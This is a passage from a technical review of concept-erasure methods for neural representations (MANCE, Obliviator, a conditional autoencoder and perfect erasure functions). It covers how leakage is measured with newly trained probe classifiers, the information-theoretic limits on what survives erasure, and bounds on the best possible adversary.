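MANCE, short for "manifold aware concept erasure", is meant to limit the damage by restricting where vectors can move. It is based on the assumption that the vectors a network computes from real inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension than the full space. Avitan and colleagues' manifold constraint hypothesis is that, of two edits that affect the target concept equally, the one that stays on the manifold preserves other concepts better.

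Each round makes one small edit to every vector x:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of x among the original, unedited representations, subtract their average, and compute the main directions in which they vary. These local principal components approximate the manifold near x.
2. Project the probe's gradient onto these directions, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more. Call the result û, after rescaling it to length 1.
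3. Replace x with x − λ⟨x, û⟩û, where λ = min(64, 0.1·r / |⟨x, û⟩|) and r is the average distance from x to its neighbours. The vector therefore moves by at most a tenth of that distance.

MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe from scratch every eight rounds. The number of directions in step 1 comes from an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension, with a minimum of eight.

When λ is below 2, the third step reduces the component of x along û, as Avitan and colleagues describe. But the average λ in their language-model experiments was about 29, which reverses the component and makes it about 28 times as large. The direction of the move also depends on the sign of ⟨x, û⟩, not on the probe's score. Suppose a linear probe separates the classes at x₁ = 5. IGBP would move vectors at 4 and 6 to 5, but MANCE moves both downwards, and they remain as easy to separate as before if their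 caps are equal. Because the formula doesn't ensure that a vector moves towards the boundary, the support for the method comes from its measured results.

Before the rounds begin, MANCE+ applies LEACE, and MANCE++ applies LEACE followed by the projection that deletes the two leading covariance differences. The probes then find only what these simpler methods miss.

Like IGBP, MANCE needs no concept label for a new input. But it looks up neighbours among the original training vectors in every round, so anyone who deploys it has to keep the unerased data, as with kernel SAL. In one test, fitting and applying MANCE took about eight minutes, compared with 20 seconds for IGBP. MANCE's output vectors are the same size as its input vectors, unlike Obliviator's.

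### Results in 119 settings

Avitan and colleagues tested 39 combinations of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three concepts: gender in biographies, sycophancy, and the safety of a response. They tested another 80 settings on photographs from CelebA, which the image model CLIP turns into vectors. In these settings, they erased each of 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, and separately checked the damage to the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated.

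They compare erasers at a fixed limit on damage, measured as the drop in accuracy on the control concepts. For each eraser, they take the round within that limit where a newly trained attacker's accuracy is closest to the majority-class rate. The table shows this gap in percentage points, averaged over the language-model settings where the eraser stayed within the limit (at least 36 of the 39 here).

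| First eraser | Alone, damage up to 1 point | With MANCE added | Alone, damage up to 5 points | With MANCE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| INLP | 15.2 | 1.8 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
| IGBP | 11.5 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| None | – | 4.5 | – | 2.2 |

Adding MANCE removed most of the leakage that this attacker could detect. With the damage limit at 3 points, MANCE++ reduced leakage to 0.1 points in the 37 settings where it stayed within the limit. Adding MANCE to Obliviator changed nothing, because the attacker was already at chance against Obliviator alone in the few settings where Obliviator met the limits.

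On the photographs, the result depended heavily on the choice of control concepts. MANCE++ erased the attribute "male" to chance while lowering accuracy on the five least correlated attributes by at most 1 point. With the most correlated attributes as controls, including lipstick, heavy make-up and the absence of a beard, the attacker still beat the majority-class rate by 37.3 points, exactly as after LEACE alone, even though accuracy on the controls was allowed to fall by up to 5 points. LEACE alone seemed to erase 16 of the 40 attributes, but many of these are rare, such as baldness, so accuracy at the majority-class rate is weak evidence of erasure.

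### Does confinement to the manifold explain the gains?

To test their hypothesis, Avitan and colleagues ran MANCE++ without the projection onto local directions. With up to 3 points of damage allowed, this version left an average of 9.8 points of leakage in the language-model settings and stayed within the limit in only 30 of those 39 settings. They conclude that the manifold constraint accounts for the gains.

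However, the unconfined version also lacks the cap on each vector's movement. It uses λ = 29.31, the average from MANCE++, for every vector. MANCE uses such a large λ only for vectors with a small component along û. If the update formula is otherwise unchanged, the same λ moves a vector with a large component much too far. The unconfined version's leakage was no lower than the 8.9 points left by the two preliminary steps alone, so its 60 rounds achieved little or nothing, perhaps because the steps were too large. Testing a version with the cap but without the projection would show whether the cap or the projection matters.

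The difference was smaller on the photographs. With the least correlated controls and up to 5 points of damage, leakage was 0.7 points without confinement and 0.0 with it.

The intrinsic dimension estimates also fit the hypothesis poorly. Avitan and colleagues expect confinement to help less as the intrinsic dimension approaches the dimension of the whole space. They estimate 34 to 53 dimensions for the sycophancy data and 365 to 461 for the gender data, so confinement should help more on sycophancy. But the two preliminary steps had already removed nearly all detectable sycophancy information, and the rounds of MANCE++ contributed most on gender.

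### When to stop

Each round shows only that the latest probe has failed, and a new one may succeed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) encountered this problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, when they trained a text encoder and an adversary against each other. The tweets had balanced labels, so guessing was right half the time. After training, the adversary predicted the writer's dialect with 49.0% accuracy, but a new classifier with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same data. On tweets not used to train the encoder, it reached 59.7%. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

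IGBP guards against this failure by training a new probe in every round. It stops when the new probe's accuracy is within 2 points of the majority-class rate, or when accuracy on the main task falls below 98% of its original value. The second condition requires task labels. On the BERT biographies, profession accuracy on the test set was still above the 98% threshold at the end, so the first condition probably ended the run. If so, the last probe's accuracy was at most about 56%, while the larger attacker in the table reached 69.7%. Iskander and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well its probes perform and may do poorly when data are scarce.

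With nonlinear probes, moving a vector to defeat a second probe can take it off the first probe's boundary, so the first probe may work again. INLP can avoid this with linear probes because its final vectors lie in the intersection of all the probes' null spaces, where every earlier probe gives a constant score. Even if every new probe of a certain kind failed, the vectors would at most be protected against classifiers of that kind, and only if training had found the best one. Akbari and colleagues' support vector machine succeeded where their neural networks failed, so it isn't safe to assume that training found the best classifier or that the protection extends to other kinds.

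MANCE's evaluation is less demanding than IGBP's. The attacker has hidden layers of 128 units and trains for 200 steps, whereas the probes inside MANCE have 512 units and train for 800. This attacker can miss information. After LEACE alone, it predicted gender from the Gemma-3-12B vectors with 53.9% accuracy, exactly the majority-class rate, while its average over all 13 models was 74.3%. After the covariance step, its accuracy on Gemma-3-12B rose to 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the attacker must have failed to detect some after LEACE alone.

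Avitan and colleagues also choose the best round using the attacker's accuracy on the test data. With up to 60 rounds to choose from, one may look like complete erasure partly by chance, while LEACE has only one result. They say that their figures are measurements with a fixed type of probe, not guarantees, and that they checked for damage only to the control concepts they had chosen.

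## What do newly trained attackers recover, and what does erasure cost?

A weak attacker can make an eraser look better than it is, as in MANCE's evaluation, so leakage figures for two erasers are comparable only if the same attackers produced both. Most comparisons that meet this condition come from teams testing their own new eraser against older ones.

### The attack protocol

An evaluator fits the eraser on training data, freezes it, and trains new classifiers for the concept and the task on the erased vectors. Leakage is the highest accuracy that any of the new concept classifiers reaches on test vectors. Most erasers have a setting that controls how much they remove, so repeating this at several settings gives a curve of utility against leakage.

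A single point on the curve of leakage against damage can mislead. Simai and colleagues trained their conditional autoencoder on BERT vectors of the biographies. After 200 epochs, gender accuracy was 60.4% and profession accuracy was 76.3%. After 500 epochs, they were 54.7% and 72.3%. The longer training reduced leakage but did more damage, so neither result is better overall, and a fair comparison has to hold either leakage or damage fixed.

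The three main evaluations use different attackers. Akbari and colleagues use their ten networks and support vector machines, Simai and colleagues use three runs of a network with five hidden layers, and Avitan and colleagues use one smaller network. Taking the highest of several test scores slightly overstates leakage, which is safer than understating it.

Akbari and colleagues plot the lowest curve from several training runs of the eraser, while Simai and colleagues plot the best of five runs, both for their own method and for Obliviator. Training an eraser only once will probably give a somewhat worse result than the best of five.

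### Earlier erasers against stronger attackers

In 2023, KRaM and FaRM seemed to have nearly solved the problem, since attackers predicted dialect with only about 54% accuracy on the balanced DIAL tweets. In the same test, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured 80.1% accuracy after Kernelized Concept Erasure, worse than the 69.5% after the linear method INLP. Their attacker was the standard neural network from the scikit-learn library, which has one hidden layer of 100 units by default.

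Akbari and colleagues tested INLP, kernel SAL, FaRM, KRaM and AdS, an adversarial method, against their ten attackers. On frozen BERT vectors erased with the best of these methods, attackers still scored 12 points above chance on DIAL-Mention, 9 on DIAL-Sentiment and 8 on the biographies. When BERT was fine-tuned for the task before erasure, the gaps were 12, 13 and 14 points. Obliviator reduced attackers to close to chance in all six cases.

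For the biographies, a gap of 8 points means gender accuracy of about 62%. FaRM's developers had measured 55.6% on BERT vectors of the same dataset, and LEOPARD's developers had measured 56.4% for KRaM. Stronger attackers would be expected to produce such an increase, but they may not account for all of it because the training runs also differed.

The older methods were also sensitive to which language model produced the vectors. When the biographies were encoded with GPT-2 instead of BERT, FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy nearly to chance, even though the two models' vectors are the same size. Obliviator's curve hardly changed.

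### The 2026 comparisons

Simai and colleagues compared their autoencoder with Obliviator at similar gender accuracies. On BERT vectors, with gender accuracy at about 56%, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at 74%, while Obliviator kept it at 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The autoencoder also did better on vectors from GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA. Compared with the version of Obliviator that uses task labels, it did equally well on the DIAL-Mention tweets and better on the DIAL-Sentiment tweets when leakage was low.

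However, Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator differently from its developers, Akbari and colleagues. The developers trained each encoder for about 25 steps on the full dataset, and their published timings imply roughly 100 rounds to erase gender from the BERT vectors without using profession labels. Simai and colleagues ran at most 15 rounds and trained in smaller batches. They trained the encoder for about 89 seconds per round on a newer graphics card, compared with about 4 seconds in the original. Obliviator is designed to train briefly in each round, so the longer rounds may have reduced its profession accuracy somewhat.

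Avitan and colleagues instead limited the damage to other concepts and measured the leakage that remained. Across 39 combinations of language model and concept, MANCE++ left less leakage than Obliviator at every limit. The difference was clearest for gender in the biographies. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance on 3 of 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by up to 1 point, and on 12 when it could fall by up to 5. Obliviator did not reach chance on any model at either limit.

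The table collects these results. Figures from different teams are not comparable, because the vectors, training sets and attackers differ.

| Tested by | Data and vectors | Held equal | Newer eraser | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbari and colleagues | DIAL-Mention, DIAL-Sentiment, biographies; fine-tuned BERT | nothing | Obliviator: leakage near 0 | best earlier eraser: leakage 12, 13, 14 points |
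| Akbari and colleagues | the same data; frozen BERT | nothing | Obliviator: leakage near 0 | best earlier eraser: leakage 12, 9, 8 points |
| Simai and colleagues | biographies; BERT | gender accuracy about 56% | autoencoder: profession 74% | Obliviator: 56% and 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | biographies; GPT-2 | gender accuracy about 58% | autoencoder: profession 70% | Obliviator: 56–65% |
| Simai and colleagues | biographies; DeepSeek | gender accuracy about 57% | autoencoder: profession 76% | Obliviator: 50–70% |
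| Simai and colleagues | biographies; LLaMA | gender accuracy about 63% | autoencoder: profession 81% | Obliviator: 66–74% |
| Avitan and colleagues | 39 language-model settings | damage up to 1 point | MANCE++: leakage 1.6 points | Obliviator: 4.3 points |
| Avitan and colleagues | 39 language-model settings | damage up to 3 points | MANCE++: leakage 0.0 points | Obliviator: 4.0 points |
| Avitan and colleagues | 39 language-model settings | damage up to 10 points | MANCE++: leakage 0.0 points | Obliviator: 2.7 points |

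The averages for MANCE++ cover only the settings where MANCE++ stayed within the limit, which were 33 of 39 at 1 point, 37 at 3 points and all 39 at 10 points. Scores below chance also offset scores above chance in these averages.

The number of settings covered by the Obliviator averages is less clear. In one table by Avitan and colleagues, Obliviator is within the 1-point limit in all 39 settings and at chance in 13. In another, it is within the limit in only 13, with no leakage in any of them. The second table may count only the settings where Obliviator reached chance. If so, the claim that Obliviator's low leakage comes from covering only easy settings is wrong for the language models, although MANCE++ still has the lower average.

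### Which method is best?

Simai et al. and Avitan et al. each claim the best results so far, but neither paper tests the other's method. Both methods beat Obliviator, but that doesn't show which of the two is better. The autoencoder's evaluation uses vectors from the models' final layers, while MANCE's uses vectors from halfway through each model and only 7,200 training examples per setting. MANCE's results on gender look better, with attacker accuracy at chance and a loss of at most 5 points on most models, but its attacker was smaller and had fewer training examples.

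Every winning method in the table was developed by the team that ran the test. Teams know how to tune their own eraser and have less reason to spend time on a rival's. The two reruns of Obliviator by rival teams are the closest these papers come to independent replication. In both, it lost a lot of profession accuracy before gender accuracy reached chance, but Obliviator's unusual training schedule in one rerun and its small training sets in the other could have contributed.

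### Is the concept gone when attackers are at chance?

Simai and colleagues attacked their erased vectors with three more types of classifier. The table shows concept accuracy.

| Attacker | Biographies | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network, four hidden layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
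| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

They conclude that their results do not depend on the type of attacker. That is fair for the biographies and DIAL-Sentiment, but on DIAL-Mention, measured leakage was 7.2 points with the nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest classifiers, and 2.8 with the neural network. The main results use only neural networks, so they may understate leakage on DIAL-Mention.

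Akbari and colleagues also tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers, and neither recovered more than their usual ten attackers did. They also report that the larger network's accuracy fell almost to chance even on its training examples, which they take to mean that the vectors of women and men now overlap. But a nearest-neighbour classifier can label its training examples perfectly as long as no two vectors are identical, so the result may reflect the limits of the network, as it did for their smaller networks in the test with the simplified eraser.

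Their fairness results allow another check. For each profession, they compared how often a classifier predicted it for women and for men, and averaged the differences. Under independence, this average would be zero apart from sampling noise. On frozen BERT vectors it fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. Assuming an unweighted average over the 28 professions, the differences after erasure add up to 0.41. An attacker who knows only the predicted profession, and guesses the likelier gender, is then right with probability

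½(1 + Σ|0.537·m − 0.463·w|) ≥ ½(1 + 0.537 × 0.41 − 0.074) ≈ 0.57

where m and w are the shares of men and women for whom the classifier predicts a given profession, and 0.074 is the difference between 0.537 and 0.463. The result is above the majority-class rate of 53.7%. Either these predictions come from a round before erasure was complete, or the ten attackers missed gender information that the profession classifier's output reveals. On DIAL-Mention the same measure fell from 0.219 to 0.006, much closer to what independence requires.

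The small test sets make accuracy estimates noisy. Avitan and colleagues count a result as chance-level if accuracy is within half a percentage point of the majority-class rate, but with 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about one point. For the 300 test photographs, it is almost three points. Because they also choose the best round on these test data, their count of settings at chance is probably too high.

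Dependence can also be too weak for these attackers to find. The permutation tests with 5,000 tweets detected some remaining dependence on dialect in the autoencoder's vectors, but it was much weaker than before erasure. HSIC on held-out tweets had fallen by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment. That reduction may be enough for a user worried about a classifier picking up dialect by accident, but it may not be enough against an attacker with a large labelled dataset.

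### Where does the cost come from?

Much of the profession accuracy lost in erasure is due to the method used. On the BERT biographies, a profession classifier is 80.5% accurate before erasure. When gender classifiers are about 56% accurate after erasure, profession accuracy falls by about 24 points with Obliviator without profession labels and by 6.5 with the autoencoder. So at least 18 of Obliviator's 24 points were avoidable at that level of measured leakage. A better eraser might also reduce the 6.5-point loss.

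Task labels can help an eraser preserve task information. Akbari and colleagues found that they helped most on DIAL-Mention. The task there has only two classes, so it accounts for little of the information that an eraser without labels tries to preserve. On the biographies, the labels mattered mainly in the last stages of erasure. Fine-tuning BERT for the task also helped, because it made the task information more prominent.

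Erasure harms the task partly because the concept and the task are correlated. Before erasure, the calculation with predicted professions gives a gender accuracy of at least 62%, so an eraser that left all those predictions unchanged could not lower gender accuracy below 62%. Simai and colleagues found that the topic of a text opening, as one of 20 clusters, predicts whether the opening is toxic with 71.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Erasing toxicity completely must therefore also remove some information about the topic.

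They isolated this effect with the synthetic vectors from their conversion test, in which they could set how strongly the concept depended on one of the three coordinates. The autoencoder reduced concept accuracy to chance at every strength of dependence. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. The photographs show the same tendency, though real representations don't separate so neatly. With the least correlated controls, MANCE++ stayed within the 1-point damage limit for 39 of the 40 attributes and within the 3-point limit for all 40. With the most correlated controls, those counts fell to 19 and 34. Obliviator's counts fell from 15 and 29 to 2 and 15.

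Data collection can also create a correlation. Akbari and colleagues drew samples of tweets in which those in African-American English made up between 50% and 80% of the happy tweets and a correspondingly smaller share of the sad ones. Without using sentiment labels, they erased dialect from the vectors of DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. The table shows sentiment accuracy as they lowered the attackers' accuracy on dialect.

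| African-American English among happy tweets | Before erasure | Dialect accuracy 75% | Dialect accuracy 65% | Dialect accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowered task performance by less than one point in the balanced sample and by almost 15 points in the most skewed one. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to bias in the estimate of HSIC, because a skewed sample misrepresents the true dependence. But within the skewed sample, sentiment does predict dialect with 80% accuracy, so the eraser has to remove sentiment information to hide dialect. Balancing the eraser's training data should avoid most of the loss if the skew is an accident of sampling. But if the data people will use the vectors on is skewed in the same way,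 sentiment would still predict dialect there, and the vectors would still leak it.

The role of the language model is harder to establish. With Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues got better trade-off curves on LLaMA and DeepSeek vectors than on BERT vectors. When they used profession labels on DeepSeek, profession accuracy fell only mildly. They take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects dependencies a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world.

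Simai and colleagues' results do not show this pattern. Profession accuracy on DeepSeek was 84.8% before erasure, so the autoencoder lowered it by about 8.5 points, compared with 6.5 on BERT at nearly the same gender accuracy. The lower of their two Obliviator results was also worse on DeepSeek, at about 50%, than on BERT, at 56%. With the autoencoder, DeepSeek's vectors predicted profession better than BERT's both before and after erasure, but they lost more accuracy. The models also differ in ways unrelated to their ability. Each BERT vector comes from a single token, while the other models' vectors are averages over all the tokens in the text, and DeepSeek's vectors have 4,096 coordinates to BERT's 768.

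## When is perfect erasure possible, and how much information survives it?

Even the best eraser usually has to lose some useful information. We can use information theory to find the least that any eraser must lose to achieve perfect erasure, meaning that Z and C are independent.

Entropy, H(X) = Σ p(x)·log₂(1/p(x)), measures uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely values has two. The conditional entropy H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when C is known. Mutual information, I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from knowing Z.

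### The upper bound

The chain rule, applied earlier to the conditional autoencoder, also holds for an eraser that adds noise, as long as it does not see C:

I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C)

Under perfect erasure the first term is zero, so I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|C). An eraser reaches this bound when Z and C together determine X.

Since H(X|C) = H(X) − I(X;C), a perfect eraser must lose at least as many bits as X contained about C. If C has two values, X contains at most one bit about it. Suppose X is one of 1,000 different, equally likely biographies, 537 of men and 463 of women. Identifying a biography takes 9.97 bits, and under this bound, an eraser that removes gender can keep at most 8.97. An eraser can't always reach the bound.

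### Why a one-to-one eraser removes nothing

If different inputs always produce different outputs, an attacker can in principle undo the eraser, so Z contains exactly as much information about C as X did. The attacker doesn't need to know the inverse, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn to predict C from Z directly. To remove information, an eraser must therefore merge inputs from different classes or add noise.

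Linear erasers merge vectors that differ only in the deleted directions, but a finite collection of real vectors rarely contains two such vectors. LEACE is therefore usually one-to-one on that collection, so in this strict sense it removes no information and only makes the information harder to use.

### An example with four representations

Suppose two classes are equally frequent. In class 0, X is a or b with probability 1/2 each, and in class 1, X is c or d with probability 1/2 each. Then H(X) is 2 bits and H(X|C) is 1 bit. An eraser can merge a with c and b with d. Each value of the output Z then has probability 1/2 in both classes, so Z is independent of C and keeps one bit of information about X, the most the bound allows.

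If the probabilities in class 1 change to 3/4 for c and 1/4 for d, the bound falls to about 0.91 bits. A deterministic eraser must give every output the same total probability in both classes. Class 0 can contribute 0, 1/2 or 1 to an output, and class 1 can contribute 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. These agree only at 0 and 1, so the eraser must send every input to the same output, and no information survives.

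Adding noise can help the eraser preserve information. For example, it can send a to output 1, b and d to output 2, and c to output 1 with probability 2/3 and to output 2 otherwise. Class 1 then reaches output 1 with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as class 0, so Z is again independent of C. Z keeps 1 − 3/8 × 0.918, or about 0.66 bits, where 3/8 is the overall probability of c and 0.918 is the entropy of the eraser's random choice for c.

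A third output closes the remaining gap:

| Input | Probability of output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both classes, the three outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Anyone who knows both Z and C can work out X. For example, output 2 means b in class 0 and c in class 1. The eraser therefore keeps the full 0.91 bits.

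### Perfect erasure functions

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), Basu Roy Chowdhury and others look for erasers that reach the bound. They state the general problem as maximising I(X;Z) while keeping I(C;Z) within a small limit, then focus on a limit of zero. They assume that X has finitely many values, more than C has, and that no value of X occurs in two classes, so the representation determines the concept, as in the example.

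They argue that an eraser can reach the bound only if the class distributions are permutations of each other, meaning every class has the same list of probabilities. The perfect erasure function then matches each value in one class with an equally probable value in every other class, and gives the matched values the same output. The eraser in the first version of the example works this way.

When the lists differ, the eraser maps each class at random onto a shared target distribution Q. To preserve the most information, each map uses the minimum entropy coupling, the lowest-entropy joint distribution of inputs and outputs with the required probabilities. Finding this coupling exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. The candidates for Q are the class distributions and the result of a numerical search. In the example, using the distribution of class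 0 as Q gives the eraser that keeps 0.66 bits.

The eraser with three outputs is a counterexample to their claim that no eraser can reach the bound when the class distributions differ. Their argument covers only deterministic erasers. The same idea gives a randomised eraser that reaches the bound whenever the class distributions are finite and don't overlap, so that the representation determines the concept. For each class, this eraser divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each value, with lengths equal to the values' probabilities. It then replaces x with a uniformly random point from x's segment. The point is uniformly distributed over the whole interval in every class, so it is independent of C. Together with C, it identifies the segment and therefore x.

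The permutation condition is also sensitive to class sizes. In the sample of 1,000 biographies, each man's vector has probability 1/537 within its class and each woman's has 1/463. Since 537 and 463 have no common factor, no group containing only some of the men has the same probability as a group of women, so the only deterministic eraser that is perfect on this sample maps every vector to the same point. With 500 men and 500 women, any one-to-one pairing of the men's vectors with the women's would reach the bound.

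But most of those pairings would match people of different professions. As with the codes x₁ and x₂ in the coin-flip example, an eraser can keep as many bits as possible and still lose the ones a task needs.

### Perfect erasure functions on real data

The group first tested their erasers on synthetic three-dimensional vectors from a known finite set, with 10,000 samples per class. When the class distributions were equal, the perfect erasure functions reached the bound. When the distributions differed, erasure was still complete but less information survived. INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while FaRM and KRaM removed the concept along with much of the other information.

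They then erased gender from GloVe vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments. They report clearly lower leakage than the other methods, and utility similar to FaRM's and KRaM's. However, they measured leakage with the same small scikit-learn network used in KRaM's evaluation, and a stronger attacker might recover more. The proof of perfect erasure doesn't rule this out, because it requires the true class distributions, which the group had to estimate from samples on real data.

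They justify assuming finite support on the grounds that English has a finite number of words. This is reasonable for GloVe, where an eraser could be a table with one row per word, but a new biography generally produces a vector that no table contains. Their algorithm also splits the data by concept label and maps each class separately, so someone applying it to a new vector must know or infer the label. If the estimated distributions are wrong, the separate maps may leave traces of the class, as QLEACE's maps do.

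### When the representation only hints at the concept

When the classes overlap, a perfect eraser can preserve far less information than the bound allows. Suppose X and C are each a fair coin flip, and they agree 60% of the time. H(X|C) is then 0.97 bits. Any output that is more likely for one value of X is also more likely for one value of C, so it reveals something about the concept. A perfect eraser must therefore ignore X entirely and preserve no information about it.

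Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, study the same problem under the name "perfect privacy". They call it feasible if some Z is independent of the private variable but still depends on the data. For finite data, we can restate their condition as requiring a function g(x), not zero everywhere, whose average is zero in every class. An eraser can then output 1 with probability ½ + δ·g(x), for a small δ, and 0 otherwise. This probability depends on x but averages ½ within every class.

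Requiring g to average zero in each class gives one linear equation per class, and g has one unknown per value of X. A nonzero solution exists whenever X has more values than C. For the two coins, there are two equations and two unknowns, and the only solution is zero.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives its feasibility condition from principal inertia components, which *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) uses to describe dependence. The first component is the largest squared correlation between any function of X and any function of C. Each later component is the largest squared correlation among functions uncorrelated with those already chosen. If X has no more values than C and the smallest component is zero, some function of X is uncorrelated with every function of C and can serve as g.

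Rassouli and Gündüz also show how to find the best perfect eraser for finite data. Each output z implies a distribution over the values of X. If the output is independent of the class, all of these distributions must give the same class probabilities, so they lie in a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The best eraser uses only the distributions at the polytope's corners, and a linear program finds how often to use each one.

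In the paper's example, X has four values and C has two. The listed probabilities give X 1.75 bits of entropy and 0.13 bits of information about C. H(X|C) is therefore 1.62 bits, but the best perfect eraser keeps only about 0.92. (The paper's printed figures differ because of arithmetic errors.) Erasing the 0.13 bits about C removes 0.83 bits in total.

They also prove that nothing can survive perfect erasure when X is a single number that is jointly Gaussian and correlated with a continuous concept C. The proof relies on the fact that Gaussian blurring never makes two different distributions identical, which is also why the Gaussian kernel is characteristic. An eraser that also has access to C can preserve information by subtracting the part of X that C predicts, since the remainder is independent of C. Information can also survive when X has several coordinates that are jointly Gaussian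 with C, because any linear combination of them that is uncorrelated with C is also independent of it.

For continuous data, infinitely many bits can survive perfect erasure and still leave a large error in predicting the original value. Rassouli and Gündüz give an example in which X is uniform between 0 and 1 in one class and between 0 and 2 in the other. The fractional part of X has the same distribution in both classes, so an eraser can release it to any number of decimal places without revealing the class. Each extra decimal place adds information, but 0.3 and 1.3 still have the same fractional part. If the classes are equally frequent, even the best perfect eraser leaves a mean squared error of 0.19 in predicting X, compared with 0.27 for always guessing the mean.

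### The privacy funnel

Someone who can accept some leakage may want to keep more information than perfect erasure allows. The privacy funnel gives the smallest possible leakage I(C;Z) among erasers that keep at least u bits about X. Calmon and colleagues bound it from both sides:

max(0, u − H(X|C)) ≤ smallest leakage ≤ u·I(X;C)/H(X)

The lower bound follows from the chain rule. A crude eraser achieves the upper bound by releasing X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and releasing nothing otherwise. Better erasers can leak less, although *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes this upper bound as the minimum leakage.

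When X determines C, an eraser can reach the lower bound by releasing X unchanged in some cases and a perfectly erased version in the rest. In the first version of the four-value example, releasing each one half the time keeps 1.5 bits and leaks 0.5 bits. The crude eraser would leak 0.75 bits to keep the same amount.

### The maximal-retention theorem

Simai and colleagues prove a theorem that gives conditions under which a code reaches the bound. They assume that X = f(U,C), where U is all the remaining content. U must be independent of C, and f must be injective, meaning that different pairs (u, c) always give different representations. Suppose that the code Z is independent of C and that a decoder can rebuild X exactly from Z and C. Then

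I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U)

The first equality follows from the proof of the bound, because perfect reconstruction makes H(X|Z,C) zero. Only the second equality needs the assumptions about f and U. Within each class, f merely relabels the values of U, so X has the same entropy there as U. Since U is independent of C, that entropy is H(U) in every class.

For finite data, these assumptions imply the permutation condition, because if every class is a relabelling of the same U, every class has the same list of probabilities. In the second version of the four-value example, no such U exists, and no deterministic code can meet both of the theorem's conditions.

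If the content U is correlated with the concept C, H(X|C) equals H(U|C), which is smaller than H(U) by I(U;C). A perfect eraser must then lose at least that much information about the content. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is idealised, so they varied this correlation in their synthetic vectors.

In their most extreme setting, the concept is the quartile of one Gaussian coordinate. An eraser cannot keep this coordinate without revealing the quartile, but it can keep the coordinate's relative rank within its quartile, which has the same distribution in all four. From the rank and the quartile, a decoder can rebuild the coordinate exactly. Perfect reconstruction and independence are therefore possible even here, but the U that survives is the rank instead of the coordinate. On its own, the rank predicts only about a tenth of the coordinate's variance. An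 autoencoder could reach zero loss this way and still discard most of what a user wanted from the coordinate.

Simai and colleagues also cover imperfect reconstruction. Suppose an error in X causes an error at most L times as large in U when the concept is known. If the decoder's mean squared error is ε, someone with Z and C can recover U with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. For example, let U be 1 or −1 with equal probability, with L = 1 and ε = 0.01. Rounding the recovered value to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, then gives the wrong answer at most 1% of the time, and Z retains at least 0.92 of U's one bit for someone who knows C. For a language model's representations, L is unknown. The result also does not limit leakage, since it holds whether or not Z is independent of C.

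The theorem assumes independence and does not prove that training achieves it. Training lowers an estimate of HSIC computed from batches of examples, and gradient descent may stop before even that estimate reaches its minimum. The permutation tests found dependence in the codes for the tweets, so the theorem does not apply to those codes.

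## Can it be certified that no downstream classifier will recover the concept?

An attacker that recovers the concept proves that an erased representation leaks, but the representation may still leak even if every attacker tested fails. A certificate is a proven upper limit on how well any classifier could predict the concept. A user may accept some dependence between Z and C once they are sure that no attacker can gain much from it, so a certificate does not require perfect erasure.

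### The best possible adversary

Let p₀(z) and p₁(z) be the probabilities, or densities, of an erased vector z in class 0 and class 1. An adversary amounts to a set S of vectors that it assigns to class 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50% even if one class is much larger. For the set S, it is

½(P₁(S) + 1 − P₀(S)) = ½ + ½(P₁(S) − P₀(S))

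The difference P₁(S) − P₀(S) is the sum of p₁(z) − p₀(z) over all z in S. It is largest when S contains exactly the vectors with p₁(z) > p₀(z), and its maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between the classes. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2.

In the coin-flip example, the classes share no points, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1 and the best adversary is always right. In the one-dimensional example used for QLEACE, where class A is ±1 and class B is ±1 or ±3, TV is 3/8 and the best adversary's accuracy is at most 69%. QLEACE raised TV to 1 in this example, so the best adversary is always right after erasure.

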